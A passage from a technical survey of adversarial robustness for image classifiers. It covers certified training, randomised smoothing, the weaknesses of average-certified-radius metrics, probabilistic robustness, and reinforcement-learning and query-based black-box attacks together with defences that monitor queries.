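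Certified training therefore trains the network to keep the ranges narrow. It lowers a loss computed from the ranges, which is at least as high as the worst loss within the budget, while adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack finds. Melis and colleagues combine the two methods, and their final proofs use tighter bounds and split hard cases into smaller ones. Certified training lowers clean accuracy, which is 53.69% for their certified network at 8/255, compared with 73.55% for the adversarially trained one.

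Another kind of proof limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the correct label's score leads by $m$, and that lead can change by at most $K$ per unit of input distance, no perturbation shorter than $m/K$ flips the label. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid $K$, but for most networks it is far too large. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses only layers that never increase the L2 distance between two inputs, which keeps the product at 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that when $K$ is known, a certificate needs only one run of the network.

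### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the layers, so it works with a network of any size or design. Take a base classifier $f$ and add independent Gaussian noise $\eta$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=k\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

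Let $p$ be the probability of that label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $p$ is above one half, $g$ keeps the same label for every perturbation with

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point with area $p$ to its left. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. With $p = 0.99$, it is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$.

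The proof works because a small perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical length of about 14, so the clouds around $x$ and $x+\delta$ overlap heavily. Since $f$ gives the label to a share $p$ of the first cloud, it can't withhold it from too much of the second. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible $f$ is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the label's probability falls from $p$ to

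$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, a perturbation of length 0.2 can lower $p$ to about 0.68, and one of length 0.32 can lower it to one half, where the majority can change. A linear $f$ reaches this limit, so no proof that uses only $p$ can certify a larger radius.

For a neural network, $p$ has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues do it in four steps:

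1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound on $p$ is about 0.89. For $\sigma = 0.25$, using this bound instead of the observed fraction of 0.9 reduces the radius from 0.32 to 0.31.

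The remaining 0.1%, written $\alpha$, is the largest chance that a draw of noise produces a false certificate. Over 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most ten. $\alpha$ does not measure how often an attack succeeds.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. The largest possible radius is therefore about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 copies and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000, so ten times the computation extends it by less than a fifth.

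More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify. The table, from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), gives the certified accuracy, in percent, of one pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier at several L2 radii, using 10,000 copies.

| Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 28.58 | 11.22 |
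| 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 19.34 | 10.30 |

The zeros in the first row come from the cap, which is 0.80 for that noise level, not from successful attacks. The same paper proposes a second smoothed network that picks the noise level for each image, and this choice is also certified. After fine-tuning, the combination certified 45.27% at 0.5 and 17.84% at 1.25. It covers a wider range of radii than $\sigma = 0.25$ alone, but at each of these two radii the best fixed noise level does better.

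### The vote and the network behind it

The certificate covers $g$, the exact majority vote. The base network $f$ may still change its label under a tiny perturbation without contradicting the proof, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to run the vote for every picture. In the ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds.

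A vote with few copies only estimates $g$, so the prediction program abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which may bring two labels close to a tie. The program will then often abstain, even though the label of $g$ hasn't changed. The certificate doesn't account for any harm caused by abstaining.

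### The best certified accuracies

Recent smoothing methods often clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. This lets them use large pretrained classifiers. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also train the classifier on noise chosen so that the diffusion model's errors cause misclassification. The table gives leading results, in percent, from 2025 and 2026 papers. SortNet and SmoothAdv are older methods that those papers include for comparison.

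| Dataset | Norm and budget | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 65.08 | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 40.39 | SortNet |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7 | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 63.4 | SmoothAdv |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.0 | 46.6 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 74 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 64 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
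| ImageNet | L2, 3.0 | 29 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so they have a sampling margin of about nine points either way, but they are still well above the 49%, 37% and 12% that Cohen and colleagues reported at the same radii in 2019. SmoothAdv's lead at radius 0.5 is uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 images at that radius. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also reports beating the models in an earlier benchmark on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, though its method trails those that use diffusion models on ImageNet.

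Proofs without random sampling do much worse on ImageNet. The two-billion-parameter network of Hu and colleagues reaches 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. Its clean accuracy is only 41.0%, so the restricted layers greatly reduce accuracy even on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, *SortNet*-style networks with controlled rates of change lead, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the undisputed best at that budget.

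At that budget, the best accuracy under attack is 73.71%, 33 points above the best certified accuracy. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Scionis and colleagues measured 77.1% accuracy under attack for an L2-trained model, compared with a certified accuracy of 63.4%. The two figures in each pair come from different networks, so neither pair gives lower and upper bounds on the true robust accuracy of a single network. Part of each gap may be robustness that nobody can yet prove, and part may be label flips that the attacks missed.

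Comparing certified accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy, with accuracy under attack, an upper bound, can mislead when the two use different norms. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255 and 21.0% accuracy under L∞ attack at 8/255. The certified figure is higher because the attack allows much larger changes, with L2 sizes up to 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius.

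### Average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing sum up a model by its average certified radius, the mean of the radii over the test set, with zero for images that the model gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac1n\sum_i R(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=y_i].$$

Sun and colleagues, who criticised this metric in 2024, attribute its bias towards easy images to the shape of $\Phi^{-1}$, which rises ever more steeply as $p$ approaches one. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about $0.7\sigma$ to its radius. On a hard image, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing, and raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds about $0.7\sigma$, although the second change turns a wrong answer into a certified right one.

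They give an example with two equally common classes and $\sigma = 1$. One classifier ignores the image and always predicts the first class, so $p = 1$ on half the images and 0 on the rest. Another gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 100 copies per image, the second classifier has a slightly higher average certified radius, 0.756 to 0.750. With 200, the constant classifier leads by 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead as the number of copies grows. At 100,000 copies, the constant classifier averages about 1.9 and the other about 1.3.

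Trained networks also show this bias. Sun and colleagues found that the specialised training methods they tested on CIFAR-10 gave a higher average radius than plain training on noisy images, but a lower $p$ on hard images. They then discarded hard images during training, gave more weight to easy ones, and reached the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10. Of ten papers that claimed a record with a customised model, seven based the claim on average radius alone, without an improvement at every radius.

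They recommend publishing the distribution of $p$ over the test images instead. A reader can use it to calculate certified accuracy at any radius and to count the images that the model rarely classifies correctly.

### The share of perturbations that cause an error

In smoothing, $p$ is a share of random perturbations, and the vote turns it into a guarantee against all small ones. Probabilistic robustness uses such a share directly, without a vote. Draw $\delta$ uniformly at random from the allowed perturbations and let

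$$q(x) = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big].$$

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) require robustness to most perturbations instead of all. In Mu and Lim's notation, an image passes if $q(x) \le \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a tolerance such as 1%.

A classifier can be right on nearly the whole ball and still fail the standard test. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies a tenth of the L2 budget away from a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who knows the direction can flip the label with a tenth of the allowed change. A random perturbation is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so its component in any one direction is typically about 1/55 of the budget. Crossing the boundary takes a component five and a half times that size, which occurs about once in 70 million draws if the limits of the pixel range are ignored. The image therefore passes a probabilistic test at any practical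 tolerance, even though one gradient step may flip its label.

The tolerance also affects the score. If 40 of 100 images have no errors in the ball, 50 have errors on 0.1% of it, and 10 have errors on 30%, robust accuracy is 40%. With $\kappa = 1\%$, 90 images pass, but with $\kappa = 0.01\%$ only 40 do. Mu and Lim object that each paper has to justify its own $\kappa$, and that different choices make results hard to compare.

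Testing the condition by sampling adds a second parameter, the risk of a wrong result. According to Mu and Lim, Robey and colleagues estimated $q$ from 100 draws. With that many draws and a tolerance of 1%, an image whose true error share is 2% would pass about 40% of the time. An evaluator needs 299 draws without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the share is at most 1%.

Mu and Lim propose dropping the threshold and averaging each image's share of correct answers, a measure they call Tower robustness. It is 96.95% in the example above. Tower robustness is the same as ordinary accuracy on randomly perturbed test images, so it is easy to estimate, and certified accuracy is a lower bound for it too. The average doesn't show how errors are distributed across images. A model that is always wrong on three of 100 images and always right on the other 97 would score 97%.

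Robey and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness, the weaker requirement, avoids many of the drawbacks of worst-case training. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates two of their theoretical results. In high dimensions, probabilistically robust classifiers can match the accuracy of the best possible classifier, and learning them takes no more data than ordinary training, whereas worst-case learning can require arbitrarily more. These advantages arise because the classifier no longer has to resist perturbations in the rare directions that attackers look for.

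Probabilistic measures suit chance variation, such as sensor noise, if the random draws resemble what the camera produces. Uniform noise in a norm ball is a poor model of fog or a tilted camera. Against an attacker who can search with gradients, only the worst case matters, so the evidence has to come from certificates and strong attacks. An attacker who can only submit random changes falls between these two cases. If 0.1% of the allowed perturbations cause an error, a single random try almost always fails, but 1,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of at least one success.

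## The attack as a decision process

An attacker who makes 1,000 random tries spends money or time, or risks being noticed. The standard definition leaves this out because it concerns whether a misclassified image exists near $x$, which depends only on the classifier, the picture and the budget. Other research studies how an attacker chooses each action from what they have observed so far, how much money, time or risk the action involves, and whether the attacker improves with experience.

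Suppose a service starts charging ten cents for each picture it labels. The fee doesn't remove any adversarial examples, so robust accuracy stays the same. But an attacker who needs 300 queries to flip a label now pays 30 dollars per flip, and will give up if a flip is worth less than that. If the attacker learns from earlier pictures and needs only 30 queries, a flip on the same classifier costs three dollars.

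### Gains, costs and what the attacker knows

Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that a limit on $\lVert\delta\rVert$ says nothing about an attacker's effort. Research on spam had put effort into the model 14 years earlier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The spammer gains $G$ when a spam message gets through and pays $W(x, x')$ to change message $x$ into $x'$. The best plan is to find the cheapest altered message that the filter passes and to send it only if

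$$W(x, x') < G.$$

If even the cheapest disguise costs more than $G$, the spammer leaves the message as it is.

In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points when a message got through and lost 1 for each added word, so adding more than about 20 words wasn't worthwhile. On a mailing list with 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94 before the spammer altered them and all 481 after the spammer added words. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, it missed 408. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that works out which spam messages the spammer could have altered to produce each incoming message. It missed 93 when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer swapped synonyms. These results depend on the filter's designer knowing exactly how many points the spammer gains and loses, and on the spammer not expecting such a filter.

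In this model the gain determines the limit on changes, so no separate limit is needed. The same reasoning works for images. If changing an image costs $k$ per unit of distance, an attacker who knows the smallest perturbation $r(x)$ that flips the label will use it whenever $k\,r(x) < G$. The robustness–perturbation curve then gives the share of mislabeled images, which is about $1 - R(G/k)$. If the gain from a flip doubles, the attacker will accept twice the distance. The standard perturbation budget is the special case in which changes up to $\varepsilon$ cost nothing and larger ones are impossible.

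Dalvi and colleagues also had the spammer and the filter take turns repeatedly, and the filter's performance alternated between two values instead of settling. The spammer adds words that are typical of legitimate mail. The filter learns that these words occur in spam, so the spammer switches to others. Once the first words have disappeared from spam, the filter again treats them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer goes back to them.

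Their spammer knows the filter completely. In Lowd and Meek (2005), *Adversarial Learning*, the attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. The attacker has an ideal spam message, which the filter blocks, and a legitimate message, which it passes. The aim is a message that passes with as few changes to the ideal spam as possible. For a linear filter that looks only at which words are present, the search runs as follows:

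1. Start from the legitimate message and count every word in which it differs from the ideal spam as one change.
2. Undo each change in turn, and leave it undone if the message still passes.
3. Try to replace any two of the remaining changes with a single new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither helps.

Lowd and Meek proved that the result has at most twice as many changes as the passing message with the fewest changes. If some passing message had fewer than half as many changes as the result, its most useful change would do more than the result's two least useful changes combined, and step 3 would find that swap. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words.

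The search was tested on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter, which estimates each word's weight separately, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which fits all the weights together.

| Filter | Words the attacker may use | Median changes | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 |
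| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 |

Against naive Bayes, the longer word list saves about 11 word changes but takes about 236,000 more queries, so an attacker should prefer it only if avoiding one change is worth more than about 21,000 queries. Lowd and Meek's cost function doesn't include this trade-off, because it measures only word changes, and the number of queries only has to be polynomial. The medians also exclude the runs in which the attacker found no word that mattered, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

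Another weakness of the 2004 game is that each side needs to know what the other stands to gain and lose. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this unrealistic in security, where opponents hide this information. They propose that the defender describe the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs with probability distributions. A program draws many possible attackers from these distributions and works out the best attack for each. The share of draws that lead to a given attack is its predicted probability, and the defender picks the defence with the best expected result. Suppose the defender believes the spammer's gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40, and disguising a message takes ten changed words at a cost of 1 each. The defender should then expect a 75% chance that the spammer disguises it.

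Rios Insua and colleagues fit the standard attack on images into the same scheme. The defender sets the model's parameters, then the attacker observes them and chooses the allowed $\delta$ that hurts the defender most. Their approach suits a bank or mail provider that knows something about its opponents. It is much less suitable for a public benchmark, because two laboratories with different beliefs about the attacker would get different scores for the same model.

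### An attack in steps

A Markov decision process describes an attack one step at a time. At step $t$ the attacker is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. The chances of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected value of the return,

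$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is below 1, a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, later part of the 2026 Findings of the computer-vision conference CVPR, trained policies of this kind against image classifiers that reveal their class probabilities. One of their two attacks, RL Max Loss, works like this:

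- The state consists of the current image, its correct label and the model's output for the image.
- An action names five pixel values and a change to each, of at most 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1.
- The program applies the changes, moves the result back inside an L2 budget around the original picture if necessary, and queries the model once. It keeps the new image if the probability of the correct label has fallen. Otherwise it goes back to the previous image.
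- The reward is the fall in the logarithm of that probability, and a rejected action earns nothing.

Without discounting, the rewards in one attack add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\log p(y\mid x_t)-\log p(y\mid x_{t+1})\big] = \log p(y\mid x_0)-\log p(y\mid x_T),$$

because every term in between cancels. The sum is the total rise in cross-entropy from the first image to the last. An attack that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 1.10 whatever route it takes. The goal is therefore that of an ordinary fixed-budget attack, with its known flaw that a larger loss doesn't guarantee a flip.

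Discounting favors faster attacks, and it is the only penalty for queries that Domico and colleagues use. They set $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward that arrives after 100 queries counts for 37% of its value and one that arrives after 300 queries counts for 5%.

The rule for accepting changes limits what the policy can learn. An attacker that plans ahead can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.60, and one action would raise it to 0.62 but make possible a second action that cuts it to 0.35. A policy trained to maximise its return could learn to take both steps. In this attack, however, the program undoes the first step, so the policy never reaches the second. The attack is therefore hill climbing, as in Square Attack, except that a trained network proposes the changes instead of a random generator.

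Other designs let the agent revise its earlier changes. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-Box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* describes an agent that adds distortion to sensitive regions at each step and removes earlier distortion that has little effect.

The state also omits the original image, which is needed to calculate how much of the budget remains. Two attacks can reach the same current image from different originals, and the same action may then lead to different results. A policy given only the current image can't distinguish these cases.

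The second attack, RL Min Norm, drops the fixed budget and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the perturbation grows. Its undiscounted rewards sum to the fall in log-probability minus $c\lVert\delta_T\rVert_2$, where $c$ is the penalty weight. Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack similarly trades off the size of the perturbation against progress towards a flip.

### How much the learned attacks gain

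Domico and colleagues report their best case on VGG-16 with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where their attack succeeds 17 percentage points more often than Square Attack and uses 31% fewer queries. The table gives success rates, in percent, on pictures not used to train the agents. Square Attack and RL Max Loss both had an L2 budget of 0.30. The last column gives the average size of the successful RL Min Norm perturbations.

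| Dataset and network | Square Attack | RL Max Loss | RL Min Norm (average size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 53 | 59 | 62 (0.35) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 61 | 64 | 55 (0.29) |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 31 | 28 | 17 (0.12) |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 48 | 45 | 53 (0.36) |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 48 | 60 | 65 (0.42) |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 29 | 32 | 18 (0.18) |

The 17 points separate 65% from 48%, but the perturbations behind the 65% are 40% larger on average. At equal distortion, RL Max Loss leads Square Attack by 12 points on this network. Over all six rows its average lead is three points, and in two of them Square Attack wins. (Domico and colleagues also count pictures that the model got wrong from the start as successes, which raises every column.)

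Successful attacks took 255 to 344 queries on average with RL Max Loss and 262 to 350 with Square Attack. These averages leave out failed attacks, which can make a stronger attack look slower. Suppose one attack flips the labels of 50 easy pictures with 100 queries each, and another does the same but also flips the labels of ten hard pictures with 700 queries each. The second attack is better, but it averages 200 queries while the first averages 100. A plot of the success rate against the number of queries allowed avoids this problem because the success rate is calculated over all attacks, including failed ones.

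The averages also exclude the queries the agent makes during training. Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, RL Max Loss uses 91 fewer queries per success than Square Attack. If training took a million queries, the attacker would need about 11,000 successes to save that many. Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread the training queries over a long time to avoid notice, or train against a substitute model. The second option depends on how well a policy transfers between models, a question they leave to future work.

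The most distinctive claim here is that the attack improves with experience, whereas Square Attack and projected gradient descent start afresh on every picture. The evidence supports this claim, but the gains are modest. During training, the success rate of RL Max Loss rose by an average of 13.2% on VGG-16, 9.3% on ResNet-50 and 8.7% on the vision transformer. Most of the final success rate was therefore present at the start, when an untrained network proposed changes and the program kept those that helped. The trained policies did about as well on new pictures as on the training pictures, so they had learned something about the model rather than just memorising pictures.

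### Rewards that value successes differently

*Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (Bakos, Madani and Davoudi, 2024) uses a reward that looks much less like a standard loss. The agent attacks 32×32-pixel images of German traffic signs, and each action sets one pixel to one of eight intensities. The agent loses 1 point per action, gains 10 if the label flips, and loses another 10 if it has changed 32 pixels without a flip. The total reward is therefore $10-k$ for an attack that succeeds after $k$ pixels and $-42$ for one that fails.

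Under an L0 limit of 32 pixels, the success rate counts a flip after one pixel the same as a flip after 30. The return adds 10 for a flip, subtracts 10 for a failure and subtracts 1 for each pixel changed, so the first flip is worth 9 and the second −20. Suppose one policy flips 80% of pictures after ten pixels each, another flips 75% after four, and both use all 32 pixels when they fail. The first has the higher success rate but an average return of −8.4, against −6.0 for the second. The return ranks policies by how the designer values attacks, so the ranking depends on the choice of 1 and 10.

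Bakos and colleagues reported successes over the whole of training, which lasted about 24 hours per agent, rather than the return. The agents fooled ResNet-18 in about 74% of attempts, MobileNetV2 in 73% and DenseNet-121 in 83%, changing an average of 9.1, 8.6 and 6.5 pixels per success, respectively. This lifetime success rate includes early attempts, when the agent was still learning, so it reflects how long learning took, unlike a test of the finished policy. An agent that succeeds half the time in the first half of training and 90% of the time in the second scores 70%. The lifetime rate is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the agent is at the end of training, and longer training would change it.

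Bakos and colleagues also varied what the agent could see. Some agents got only the predicted label, some got every class's confidence, and others got the correct confidence for the predicted label and random numbers for the rest. More information helped at first, but by the end the success rates on each network were within one or two points of each other. The random numbers were meant as a defence, but on one class of signs they raised the attacker's success against MobileNetV2 by up to 30% compared with showing only the label. Bakos and colleagues conclude that such noise can help a learning attacker. They may be right, but this was the most extreme result among 43 classes on three networks, and they used one fixed random seed, so chance may explain much of it. The pattern across all three networks is better evidence. Agents with less information learned more slowly but finished with similar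 success rates, which suggests that hiding confidences delays the attacker but does little else.

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, published in September, go the other way and take nearly all of the sequence out of the decision process. Their state is the original picture, and it never changes. An action is a complete perturbation within an L∞ budget, and every episode ends after one action. The reward is

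$$\max_{k\ne y}\log p(k\mid x+\delta)-\log p(y\mid x+\delta),$$

which is positive exactly when the label has flipped.

The attack has only one state and one step, so the attacker has no sequence of actions to plan. The attacker repeatedly picks a perturbation, sees its score and uses the scores so far to pick a better one. Krone and colleagues do this with two small learned parts. One predicts the reward of a perturbation from those already tried. The other draws new perturbations from a bell curve for each pixel value, and a program adjusts these curves 120 times between queries according to the predicted rewards. They train both parts from scratch for each picture, so nothing learned on one picture carries over to the next, and they stop at the first flip. Like earlier attacks, the method tests whether a flip exists within the budget, but it uses techniques from reinforcement learning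 and needs fewer queries.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the new attack flipped every picture with a median of 50 queries and an average of 107, against 67 and 147 for Square Attack. On an ImageNet vision transformer at 0.05, the new attack has a lower median, 79 against 102, but a higher average, 311 against 204. Krone and colleagues quote only the median in their summary, but someone who pays for each query cares about the total. For the 1,000 test pictures, the new attack needed about 311,000 queries and Square Attack about 214,000, including the 10,000 it used on the one picture it failed to flip.

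The query count depends on whether a query means one call to the model or one picture. The attack can send several perturbed pictures in one call because none has to wait for the result of the previous one. Sending eight at a time cut the number of calls from 107 to 24 but raised the number of pictures to about 190. The better batch size depends on whether the service charges per call or per picture, and on which of the two it monitors.

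### A defender who watches the queries

The attackers described so far face a model that always treats the same picture in the same way, apart from the noise that Bakos and colleagues added. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studies a defender who reacts to the sequence of queries. The attacker sees only labels and wants a particular wrong one. The attack starts from a picture that already has that label and moves it step by step towards the picture the attacker wants misclassified, checking the label along the way. These checks produce thousands of related queries, which a defender can look for.

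Their defence handles each query in three steps:

1. A network turns the picture into a list of numbers. Training has taught it to give similar pictures similar numbers, even after someone adds noise or transforms the picture.
2. The defender measures how far these numbers are from those of the last query that it judged to be part of an attack.
3. If the distance is below a chosen radius, the service answers with the second most likely class. Otherwise it gives its true answer.

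The attacker and the defender can both learn. The defender can choose a new radius for each query, and is rewarded for catching the attacker's queries and penalized for catching anyone else's. The attacker chooses the settings of an existing attack, such as its step size, and in some tests also transformations that make its queries look less alike. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call this an adversarial Markov game. Each side sees only part of the game, since the defender doesn't know who sent a query and the attacker doesn't know whether an answer is true. When one side's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary decision process and can use reinforcement learning to look for the best response.

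In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the advantage shifted between attack and defence as each adapted, much as the theory suggests. Without a defence, learned settings greatly helped an attack with poor default settings but made little difference to one that already worked well. A defence with a fixed radius stopped most attacks that used default settings. On CIFAR-10, attacks that adapted to this defence recovered most of their success, and a defence that learned in response reduced it again. When both sides learned at once, the result varied with the details of training, so Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report the best outcome for each side. Accuracy on other people's queries fell by less than one percentage point.

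They conclude that testing against a fixed attacker is little guide to how well a defence of this kind works, and their results support this. They also report that adversarial training of the underlying network added only limited protection. This may be partly because they counted an attack as successful if it produced a wrong label at an L2 distance below 3, a threshold six times the benchmark budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

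The defence makes adversarial examples harder to find by querying the model, but doesn't remove any of them. An attacker who builds one on a substitute model and submits it once creates no sequence of queries to detect. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their defence covers only attackers who rely on repeated queries, and present it as an addition to a robust model. Robust accuracy can't measure the combined system, because the system's output for an image also depends on earlier queries.

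The defence may affect other users more than the tests suggest. In the tests, half of all queries came from a single attacker, and the rest were separate test pictures with some noise added. A service that labels video frames, or photographs that people retake several times, receives long runs of similar pictures from honest users. The defender would have to tell these apart from an attack, and would give a customer a deliberately wrong answer whenever it mistook one for the other.

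### The two views side by side

| | Perturbation within a budget | Decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One picture and the allowed changes to it | A sequence of actions and observations, sometimes over many pictures |
| Information | Fixed by the threat model, often full access | What the attacker has seen so far |
| Costs | Changes up to $\varepsilon$ are free and larger ones impossible | Changes, queries, time and detection can each have a price |
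| Learning | The attack usually starts afresh on each picture | A policy can carry experience to new pictures |
| Defender | A fixed classifier | May respond to the attacker's queries |
| Metrics | Robust accuracy, smallest perturbation, certified accuracy | Return, success within a query limit, total queries including training, improvement over time |
| Guarantees | A proof can cover every allowed perturbation | Experiments cover only the policies that someone trained |

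Most papers that treat the attack as a decision process still score success by a budget and a label flip. RL Max Loss has to flip the label within an L2 distance of 0.30, and Krone and colleagues' attack within an L∞ distance of 8/255 or 0.05. Bakos and colleagues cap the number of changed pixels at 32, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues set the limit at an L2 distance of 3, a threshold they call arbitrary. None of these papers compares its finished attacks by return, the quantity the agents learned to maximise.
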